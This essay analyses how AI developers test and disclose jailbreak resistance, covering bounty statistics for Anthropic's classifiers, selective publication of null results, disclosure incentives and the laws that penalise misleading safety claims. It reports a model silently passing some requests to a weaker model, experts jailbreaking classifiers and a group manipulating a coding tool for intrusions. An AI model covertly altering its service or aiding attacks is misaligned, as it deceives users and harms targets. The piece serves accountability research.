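The formula treats every hour as equally likely to produce a find, but skilled testers are far more likely to succeed. If only 5% of the 3,000 hours came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak, the useful total is 150 hours and the limit becomes one find per 50 hours of capable work. Experts can be quicker still. UK AISI succeeded in seven hours, and the blog post *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* reports that the testing organisation FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak in Claude Opus 4's safeguards in a six-hour test.

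Attackers also need time to learn a system. Anthropic estimated that the four people who completed the demonstration took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. The 183 people in the bounty averaged about 16 hours each if they spent 3,000 hours in total, or 26 using the higher estimate. Some surely did much more, but many may have stopped before they had a realistic chance. A thousand people trying for three hours each would also total 3,000 hours, and they might find nothing.

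Testers can fail to find a universal jailbreak because the test ends too soon. If Anthropic had closed its demonstration after five days, it could have truthfully announced that nobody had answered all eight questions. On 9 February, Anthropic researcher Jan Leike posted that somebody had passed all the levels but that a universal jailbreak had "yet to be found" (The Decoder, 2025). Four days later, Anthropic announced that a participant had found one.

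Pay affects both how hard people try and whether they report what they find. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic calculated that a top reward of $26,000 for 50 hours' work comes to $520 an hour, but only people who succeed earn that. The demonstration paid out $55,000 for about 3,700 hours, or $15 an hour on average, and the first bounty paid about $20 an hour by the central estimate. Skilled people can earn more elsewhere. Anthropic also acknowledged that its bounty would become less effective if universal jailbreaks were worth more to other buyers. Somebody who plans to sell or use a jailbreak has little reason to report it, so a lack of reports doesn't necessarily mean that nobody found one.

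Real attackers can also share what they know. Bounty hunters compete for a reward, so they have reason to keep promising ideas to themselves, and many may work on the same dead ends. Outside a bounty, one person can publish a partial success for others to finish, and once someone shares a working jailbreak, others can use it without having to find their own. Jailbreaks can also be found faster over time. Anthropic noted in 2025 that few models yet had such classifiers, and that jailbreakers would probably adapt to them.

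Other differences made the tests harder on the system than real attacks would be. Anthropic told bounty participants how the system was built. In the demonstration, people learned from an automated grader whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could keep attacking the same target. With a commercial product, it can investigate suspicious accounts and retrain the classifiers when it learns of a jailbreak. These differences may partly offset the others, but nobody has measured by how much.

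### What Anthropic reported about the later classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the system. It calls an attack high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and universal only if it does so for all eight.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk attacks found | Universal jailbreaks among them |
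|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design with two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version refused only 0.05% of real traffic, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation it needs at about 1%. It is therefore far more practical than the prototype. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, which by the same formula rules out only rates above one per 580 hours.

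Whether testers found a universal jailbreak also depends on how the term is defined. The one high-risk attack on the final version got answers to six or seven of the eight questions. In a footnote, the researchers define universal jailbreaks as strategies that work on "a majority of target queries", and this attack could count by that standard.

The final test was also too small to show much improvement in resistance to universal jailbreaks. Testers found four in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design. At that rate, the final test's 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average, and none about 32% of the time. The high-risk attacks are slightly better evidence, because the earlier design's rate would produce 3.7 of them on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the rules between campaigns. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old ones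 to practise on, raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for less universal attacks. These changes could have raised or lowered the number of attacks testers found.

Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the third system in the table without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. So the participants in a large bounty missed jailbreaks that other people could find. The researchers also thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of the system but don't specify which ones, so readers can't tell whether any of the three tried the final version.

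### When the developer can choose which test to publish

Leaving out that footnote would have been selective disclosure. A simple calculation shows how much this can reduce the value of a null result.

Suppose a system is either strong or weak, and testers fail to find a universal jailbreak with probability 0.95 if it is strong and 0.20 if it is weak. By Bayes' rule, a reader who learns of one such failure should multiply the odds that the system is strong by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. A reader who started at even odds would then be 83% confident that it is strong.

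If the developer can run up to three independent tests and publish only a clean one, a weak system still yields a clean result 48.8% of the time, because it fails all three with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. A strong system yields one 99.99% of the time. The announcement looks the same as before, but it now multiplies the odds that the system is strong by only 0.9999/0.488, or about 2.05.

| Tests the developer may run | Chance of a clean one if the system is weak | Factor for "strong" | Confidence, starting from even odds |
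|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.77 | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.05 | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.49 | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.12 | 53% |

Readers would learn far more if the developer published every test, because a single published clean test is consistent with very different sets of results. If the developer ran three tests and all were clean, the odds of "strong" would rise by a factor of 4.75³, or about 107. If only one of the three was clean, the odds would fall by a factor of about 54.

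The probabilities are invented, though 0.20 isn't far from the 32% chance Anthropic's earlier design would have had of passing the final test. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the same people try the same attacks three times, the results will tend to agree, and the developer gains less by choosing among them.

A company could hire three teams in good faith, and its press office could then quote only the most favourable result. Confidentiality terms can have the same effect if they stop the other two teams from speaking. Readers who don't know how many tests were run have to guess, so they will trust a developer that ran only one less than it deserves. That developer can avoid this by announcing the test before it starts and promising to publish the result either way.

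### What a null result has to state

For outsiders to judge a null result, the developer needs to publish at least the following:

- Hours: the total, how the developer estimated it, and how many people spent long enough to have a realistic chance. The number of people who passed 30 or 50 hours is more informative than the number who signed up.
- Skill: how many testers had broken a comparable system before. Sharma and colleagues asked participants to rate their own experience, which is useful but hard to check.
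- Rewards: the maximum, the total paid, and what a partial success earned.
- System version: which model and safeguards the testers attacked, how often that version refused ordinary users, and whether it is the one on sale. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its early results might not carry over to its deployed classifiers, which were smaller and tuned to refuse less. Its continuing bounty, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, avoids much of this problem by giving testers the safeguards that protect its most advanced model.
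- Definition of success: how many questions an attack had to answer and in how much detail, how close the best attempts came, and which reports the developer rejected and why.
- All tests run: every campaign and outside team that attacked the same version or a close relative, including those that stopped early or found something. If the developer can't publish the details, it can still give the number of tests and how many were clean.

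## How commercial and political interests affect what is disclosed

A developer that leaves out its failed tests risks making readers suspicious. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that this suspicion can be enough to make companies publish bad results, even when no law requires it. Later work identified conditions under which the argument fails, and jailbreak testing meets most of them.

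### When silence gives a company away

Suppose three companies run the same jailbreak test on their models and get attack success rates of 2%, 10% and 30%. Customers know the three figures but not which company got which. Each company can publish its figure or stay silent, but it can't lie, because anyone can check.

In an example with three companies, the jailbreak rates are 2%, 10% and 30%, and customers know these rates but not which company has which. If no company publishes its rate, customers expect the average, 14%, from each. The company with 2% publishes because its rate is better than that. Customers then expect an average of 20% from the other two, so the company with 10% publishes too. Customers can now work out that the last company's rate is 30%, even if it doesn't publish.

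The same thing happens with any number of companies, because the company with the best unpublished result always gains by publishing it. But the argument assumes that customers know every company has a result, that publishing costs nothing, and that customers can check what a company publishes.

Ronald Dye dropped the first assumption in 1985. If a third of companies would score 2%, a third 10% and a third 30%, but half of all companies never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't, those with 30% can stay silent and pass for untested. Of the silent companies, three in four have no result and would average 14%, while one in four is hiding 30%, so customers expect 18%. Companies with 10% still publish, but those hiding 30% look far better than they are, and those that never ran the test look slightly worse on average.

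| Companies that never ran the test | Rate customers expect from a silent company |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 14.6% |

Customers can assume that a large AI developer tests its models somehow, but they rarely know whether it hired a particular outside team or followed a static test with an adaptive one. When one of those results is missing, the developer may not have run the test.

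In 1983, Robert Verrecchia had looked at the cost of publishing. In the example of the three companies, suppose that each percentage point customers expect costs a company $1 million in sales, and that publishing costs $11 million. The company with 2% still publishes, because it gains at least $12 million. The company with 10% would gain only $10 million by setting itself apart from the one with 30%, so both stay silent and customers expect 20% from each. One drawback of publishing jailbreak results is that details may help attackers or show rivals how a defence works. That is a good reason to withhold the technique, but not the number of jailbreaks the testers found.

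Outsiders also cannot check many statements about safeguards. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such statements can still carry some information if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. For example, if the strength of a model's safeguards is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the developer always wants customers to believe it is 0.1 higher than it is, exact numbers are useless because the developer would inflate them and customers would discount them. Two vague words can still inform customers. If "fair" means anything below 0.3 and "strong" means anything above, customers will guess 0.15 when they hear "fair" and 0.65 when they hear "strong". A developer whose safeguards are at 0.2 wants customers to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it honestly chooses "fair".

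If the developer wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, customers can learn nothing even from a report limited to two words, so they should ignore it. A developer that wants the highest possible rating regardless of how good its safeguards are would always say "strong".

### Interests that pull in opposite directions

Every company in these examples wants to look safe, as real developers often do, because they want to sell a model that customers and governments will accept. In the spring of 2026, a way around Claude's guardrails still worked weeks after the security company LayerX had told Anthropic about it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*. Closing it might also have stopped companies from testing their own networks. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Claude's protections have many layers and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others".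 That may be right, but it leaves unclear whether another layer would have stopped this attack. LayerX also has an interest, since it sells security.

A developer can also gain by making AI look dangerous. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can advertise how powerful the technology is. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists other motives that critics suspect and rejects them all. One is to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. Another is regulatory capture, which here means persuading the government that only a few large companies can handle AI safely. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI "czar", publicly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

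Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has angrily rejected the claim that he thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. He called it an "outrageous lie" in an interview that Fortune (2025) covered. He was responding to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips and has its own reasons to oppose restrictions.

Alexander's best evidence is that the warnings predate the companies. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he didn't work in technology. People without a stake share the concern. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

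This makes it hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears to sell software. But the evidence concerns extinction warnings, and we can infer little from it about whether Anthropic reports its jailbreak tests fairly. Someone who sincerely believes the world is safer with their company in the lead may even find it easier to justify leaving out an awkward result.

A company can advertise both its model's abilities and its safety by announcing that the model is powerful enough to be dangerous and that its safeguards hold. A developer's willingness to frighten readers about its model therefore doesn't show that it is equally frank about its safeguards.

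### Amodei's remarks on DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that surprised many people in the United States. Amodei responded with an essay supporting controls on chip exports to China. When Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, asked him soon afterwards whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek, Amodei brought up Anthropic's safety test of whether models will give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done the worst of basically any model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever".

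Amodei had several reasons to say this, whether or not it was true. DeepSeek was a new competitor, and in the same interview he urged the US to extend its export ban to another Nvidia chip, the H20. He also said that Anthropic had released something that day, presumably the Constitutional Classifiers, that made models much harder to jailbreak.

Amodei's claim was probably close to the truth. In 2025, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested six models with prompts focused on misinformation. The Spokesman-Review reports that the prompts succeeded every time against DeepSeek's and Meta's models, and more than 80% of the time against Google's and OpenAI's. These tests used jailbreaks and covered a different subject, so they support Amodei's general point that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but not his claim that they were the worst.

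Amodei also didn't say how many questions Anthropic had asked, which other models it had tested or how they had scored. An outsider could not have repeated the test from his description.

According to the ChinaTalk transcript, however, he argued for export controls because keeping the US ahead of China would give it time to make AI safe, not because of the test. Right after describing the test, he said he didn't think today's models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be within a year or two. He also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. If he had only wanted to frighten people about a rival, he could have left out both remarks.

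Some Chinese commentators still saw the criticism as political. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* quotes one who warned against using AI safety "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony", and another who complained of double standards. Neither spoke for DeepSeek. Their suspicion was reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how often DeepSeek's model refused. Anthropic could have addressed the suspicion by having a neutral party run the test on both companies' models.

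### Whether the Mythos warnings were marketing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model to secure important software. Two months later, it released Fable 5, its first model of the same class to be available to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

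Critics said the quick release showed that the warning had been publicity. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, complained that Anthropic had just "tacked some guardrails on" and that the media had fallen for the warning. He pointed out that OpenAI had done much the same in 2019, when it called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Several people behind that announcement, including Amodei, later moved to Anthropic. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* also expresses sympathy for the cynics, although it describes Fable as very impressive.

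Outside tests can show whether the warning was accurate. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers couldn't say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended one. In a later round, UK AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

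A wider review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) at writing exploits, which use a known flaw to attack a system. Some sceptics who had argued that it was no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on results for an early version or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

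Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's ability to find flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending far more on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI still concluded that the capabilities weren't just hype.

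Anthropic's warning was largely accurate about exploits but may have overstated the improvement in finding flaws. The warning was also excellent advertising, and Anthropic may have welcomed the publicity, but that isn't evidence against the test results.

The quick public release doesn't prove insincerity either. A company can believe, without contradiction, that a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards but acceptable with them. But this position makes the jailbreak results far more important, because if Fable's safeguards fail, Anthropic has given the public the abilities it said were too dangerous to release.

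Amodei has also faced the opposite criticism, that his warnings turned the public against AI. As Fortune (2026) reported, he replied in August that the real cause was a crisis of trust. In a passage Willison (2026) reproduced, he said people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of finding new ways to exploit them, and that a "glitzy marketing campaign" wouldn't help. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

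### How selection changed the record elsewhere

Even a strong motive does not prove that a developer hid a result. To measure selective publication directly, researchers need a complete list of tests to compare with the published ones. Medicine has such lists because drug companies that want approval in the US must report their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published journal articles. The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 48 of the 51 published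 trials (94%) seemed positive.

The drugs also appeared 32% more effective in published papers than in the full data, which gave readers the wrong impression whatever the cause. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had withheld papers or journals had rejected them, so the gap can't be attributed to corporate dishonesty alone.

Some of the distortion was in how people wrote up the trials. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 trials, including the original 74. Researchers reported ten negative trials as positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or changing which outcome counted as the main one. A developer could do the same by choosing its definition of a universal jailbreak after seeing how many questions attackers got the model to answer.

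Reporting has improved since. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and found that 47% of the negative ones had been reported accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs. In between, trial registration had become mandatory and a US law had required companies to report results. The researchers can't show that these rules caused the improvement, and they studied only a few drugs. More than half of the negative trials were still unpublished or misleadingly reported, although it was well known by then that the FDA had the full results.

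A smaller example in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers like to advertise a high rank there. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model on the site before choosing one to release. Meta alone had 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

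To show how private testing can help a developer, researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model to Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected in its published reply that this difference was within normal statistical error. It was, but choosing the best score is misleading for the same reason, because a developer with many tries can pick one that is high by chance.

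How much developers gained is less clear. Singh and colleagues put the simulated benefit at around 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and around 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated that a developer would gain only about 11 points from 50 versions, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test privately and that it published scores only for models available to the public. Willison thought an earlier statement from the site had avoided the main problem, that developers could submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

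The researchers never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so they showed that Meta had an opportunity to select a lucky result, but not how much it benefited. Private testing can also be innocent, because a developer needs some way to choose between versions. The same is true of jailbreak tests. If a company tries ten classifier settings and sells the one that blocked the most attacks, that setting may be the best, but some of its lead will be luck. The company should test it again with new attackers and publish the second result.

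### What pushes developers towards candour

Developers deal with the same customers, journalists and researchers every time they release a model. Suppose hiding a jailbreak would earn a company $20 million at launch but cost it $200 million in lost trust if discovered. Hiding it is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. Concern for reputation therefore discourages hiding jailbreaks most where outsiders can check the published results. This deterrent is weaker when a company cares unusually much about the next few months, for example because it is about to sell shares to the public.

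The people who run the tests have reputations to protect, since many publish under their own names and may want to work elsewhere later. Other researchers will remember if a famous result turns out to be misleading. Some testers also leave and speak openly. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him about $2 million in shares. His refusal took unusual determination, and a company that can make criticism so expensive will probably keep many other people quiet.

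Developers publish some results that embarrass them, such as Anthropic's footnote about universal jailbreaks that its bounty had missed and OpenAI's report that two models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. But without a complete list of tests, nobody can say what share of their bad results they publish.

### Why a damaging admission deserves more weight

People rarely say things that hurt them unless those things are true. For this reason, US courts sometimes accept as evidence statements against the speaker's interest that they would otherwise reject as hearsay.

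As an invented example, suppose a developer that knows of a serious jailbreak admits it 30% of the time and otherwise denies having found one. A developer that knows of none reports one by mistake 1% of the time. An admission then multiplies the odds that there is a jailbreak by 0.30/0.01, or 30, while a denial multiplies the odds that there is none by 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4. Whatever the exact figures, a denial is weak evidence if developers that know of a jailbreak usually deny it too.

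An admission deserves extra trust only if it hurts the developer's interests. "Our model may be dangerously powerful" can attract customers, even though it sounds like a confession. "Testers got our model to help with most of the attacks they tried" is much harder to use as advertising. Amodei's remark that current models weren't literally dangerous made his criticism of DeepSeek less alarming, which went against his interest at the time, so the remark deserves more trust than the criticism.

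Even a damaging admission can be strategic. A company may admit a small weakness so that readers will believe what it says about a large one, wait to disclose a flaw until it has a fix to announce, or disclose one because it knows an outsider is about to. Sometimes an admission mainly changes the subject. When Amodei said that AI companies had failed to deliver on their promises, he added that people should criticise this "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing". He may well have meant it, but that failure was also a more comfortable subject for Anthropic than messaging and marketing.

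An admission is most convincing when it is specific enough to check, comes before anyone else has found the problem, and could help a rival. Even then, it is evidence only for what it states, because a developer that honestly reports one jailbreak may still have left out another.

The same test applies to everyone else in these disputes. If Cohere had published evidence that the leaderboard favoured its own models, or LayerX had reported that Claude resisted all its attacks, that would be more persuasive than what each published. Outside testers paid by a developer have a reason to soften bad news, so their criticism of that developer also deserves extra weight.

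### Whether punishing a disclosed jailbreak discourages the next one

Suppose admitting a jailbreak costs a developer $10 million in lost sales, while hiding it costs $30 million if somebody finds out. On average, hiding it saves the developer money if the chance of discovery is below one in three. If critics react so harshly that an admission costs $20 million, that threshold rises to two in three.

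Critics can discourage disclosure without meaning to. A journalist who counts the jailbreaks in each company's system card will make the company that looked hardest and reported everything seem the least safe, and a rival that published nothing seem the safest. Governments can discourage disclosure much more strongly. Since the temporary suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, developers may also worry about losing permission to sell a model.

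The system card for Fable 5 led to a similar dispute, though not about a jailbreak. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the card that the model would silently pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Researchers complained, and the day after the launch Anthropic said it would make these switches visible to users. The disclosure led to a better product, which is a good argument for publishing such information, but a company could also conclude that leaving out the passage would have avoided the dispute.

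It is hard to know whether developers have ever left out a jailbreak for this reason, because a successful omission leaves no trace. Making omissions more expensive would encourage disclosure. In the example, if exposure cost $100 million instead of $30 million, even a developer that expected to lose $20 million by admitting a jailbreak would do better to admit it whenever the chance of discovery was above one in five. Excusing every jailbreak that a company admits would be a worse approach, because customers need to know about weak safeguards to choose a safer product, and developers would have less reason to improve if failures cost them nothing.

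## Legal penalties for misleading safety statements

A legal penalty makes hiding a jailbreak more expensive. In the earlier example of a $20 million gain and a $200 million loss of trust, hiding one was profitable only if the chance of discovery was below 10%. Adding a $1 million fine lowers that threshold to 9.95%, and adding a $1 billion fine lowers it to 1.7%. Maximum fines do differ this much between laws. The laws also differ in which statements they cover and how much they do about selective disclosure.

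| Law | Statements it covers | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Does it reach omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its own models, and about following its own safety policy | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, if they make a statement misleading or leave out a required test result |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, if they make a statement misleading |
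| EU AI Act | Information a developer gives the European Commission | European Commission | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, including incomplete answers |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Advertising and other claims to customers | FTC | Usually no fine for a first violation | Yes, if they mislead customers |
| US securities law | Share prospectuses, and other statements that investors rely on | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Investors' losses, plus fines | Yes, if they make a statement misleading |

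### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must publish a safety policy, called a frontier AI framework, and report the results of the risk assessments they carry out under it. They must also disclose whether outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a system card can serve as this report. A jailbreak result in a system card can therefore fall under the law's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk.

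But many jailbreak results don't concern catastrophic risk as California defines it. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). The model must also contribute in one of the ways the law lists. One is expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, so the ban covers a claim about jailbreaks in biology. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The ban might therefore not cover a false claim about jailbreaks that help a human hacker, although cybersecurity was the main concern about Fable 5. It also covers only claims about a developer's own models, so it wouldn't apply to a remark like Amodei's about DeepSeek.

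According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers softened the bill by, among other changes, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempting statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions to be exempt. For example, a company might announce that its model has no universal jailbreak before anyone there has opened an outside tester's email reporting one. The announcement may be sincere, but a court could still find it unreasonable.

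Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to FutureSearch, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A $1 million fine therefore matters mainly for the bad publicity and the documents that a lawsuit might make public.

SB 53 also lets developers redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as ZwillGen notes. Developers must report certain safety incidents to the state, such as actual catastrophic harm or a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way (Mayer Brown, 2025), but a jailbreak that a tester finds and nobody misuses would normally not qualify.

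New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law. They cut the fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Only the attorney general can sue under the act, so a misled customer would have to sue under another law.

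An earlier version of RAISE barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in the documents it required, according to National Law Review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarises the final ban without mentioning omissions or any requirement that the developer knew a statement was false or misleading. The attorney general may therefore find it easier to act against careless false statements, but would have to argue that leaving out a result made something the company did publish misleading. A new state office can write detailed rules under the act that could specify what developers must report about their tests.

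The federal government may still override both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) appeared the same month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding them would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

### The European Union

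The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to reduce any serious risks they find. A code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety chapter, safeguards must withstand jailbreaking, and developers must describe their tests in a report to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public gets at most a summary of that report.

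Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them, including for giving it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. If the Commission asked for every jailbreak test of a model and the developer left out the ones the model failed, the omission alone could lead to a fine. But this rule covers only what a company tells the Commission, so the same omission in a blog post wouldn't break it.

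Fines depend on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to a report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would limit a fine in 2026 to about $138 million. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so a fine in 2027 could reach $1 billion.

### Consumer protection

The FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, even if it can't prove that the company meant to deceive. Omissions can also be deceptive, so the hypothetical developer that advertised 300 hours of testing without a jailbreak, but didn't mention that another team had found one, could face FTC action.

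The FTC expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. A developer that advertises "thousands of hours" of testing needs to have done that testing, and investigators can ask for the logs. A slogan such as "safety you can trust" is much harder to challenge because no test could disprove it.

The FTC's penalties are weak. For a first violation it usually obtains an order to stop, and it can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of that order. States also have their own consumer laws. New York's attorney general can now sue out-of-state businesses over acts that affect New Yorkers, according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*. Competitors can sue each other over false advertising, including false claims about a rival's product, so a developer that invented a jailbreak result for another company's model could be sued.

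These laws do little about other people who make jailbreak claims. They impose no fine on a government that exaggerates a jailbreak, or on a hobbyist who posts a misleading screenshot without selling anything.

### What Anthropic told investors and the public

To sell shares to the public, a US company files a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the SEC. People who buy the shares can sue if the S-1 contains a false statement about something important or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the problem. To sue over other statements that influence share trading, such as a launch announcement, they have to prove that the company intended to mislead them or was reckless. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a half-truth can break the rule covering these other statements, but complete silence doesn't.

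Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and FutureSearch puts the company's closing value that day at $1.28 trillion. A 1% fall would erase $12.8 billion. Investors could recover only part of that, since many would have bought before the misleading statement, but even a small part would far exceed a state fine.

Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft S-1 on 1 June. Eleven days later, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users of Fable 5, and the company defended the model's safeguards in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and that the safeguards were "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". It also said it suspected that no developer could achieve perfect resistance.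 In July it called full robustness "probably impossible", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

The public S-1 followed in October. In it, Anthropic warned investors that its safeguards might fail. According to NDTV Profit, it also told them that its customer identity checks vary between sales channels, which could make it harder to keep out malicious users. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a further warning that the company's ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because models have become better at hiding their objectives.

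The two documents don't contradict each other, since Anthropic concedes in both that attackers may get through. The June statement puts the successful tests first, while the S-1 passages focus on what could fail.

Companies write risk warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the S-1's gloomier tone doesn't make it more honest. A developer would warn that its safeguards might fail whether they were excellent or terrible, so the warning gives investors almost no information about their quality. The comparison with every earlier model is far more informative if true, and far easier to prove wrong. SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate business claims in a draft filing, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains, but nobody had to approve the June statement.

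Readers can learn more from specific events in an S-1 than from general warnings about what may happen. US courts have found that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as possible when it has already happened, so companies have a reason to mention past failures. Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its programming tool to try to break into about 30 targets, and had succeeded in a few cases.

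Securities law doesn't always lead companies to emphasize danger. Thezvi thinks the S-1 plays down the danger "quite a lot". According to an essay in The State of AI, a company that uses its researchers' strongest language in a filing gives future opponents in court a damaging document, but if it uses milder language, its employees' public statements may contradict the filing. The essay is about extinction, but a developer whose testers speak freely about jailbreaks would have the same problem.

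### Enforcement so far

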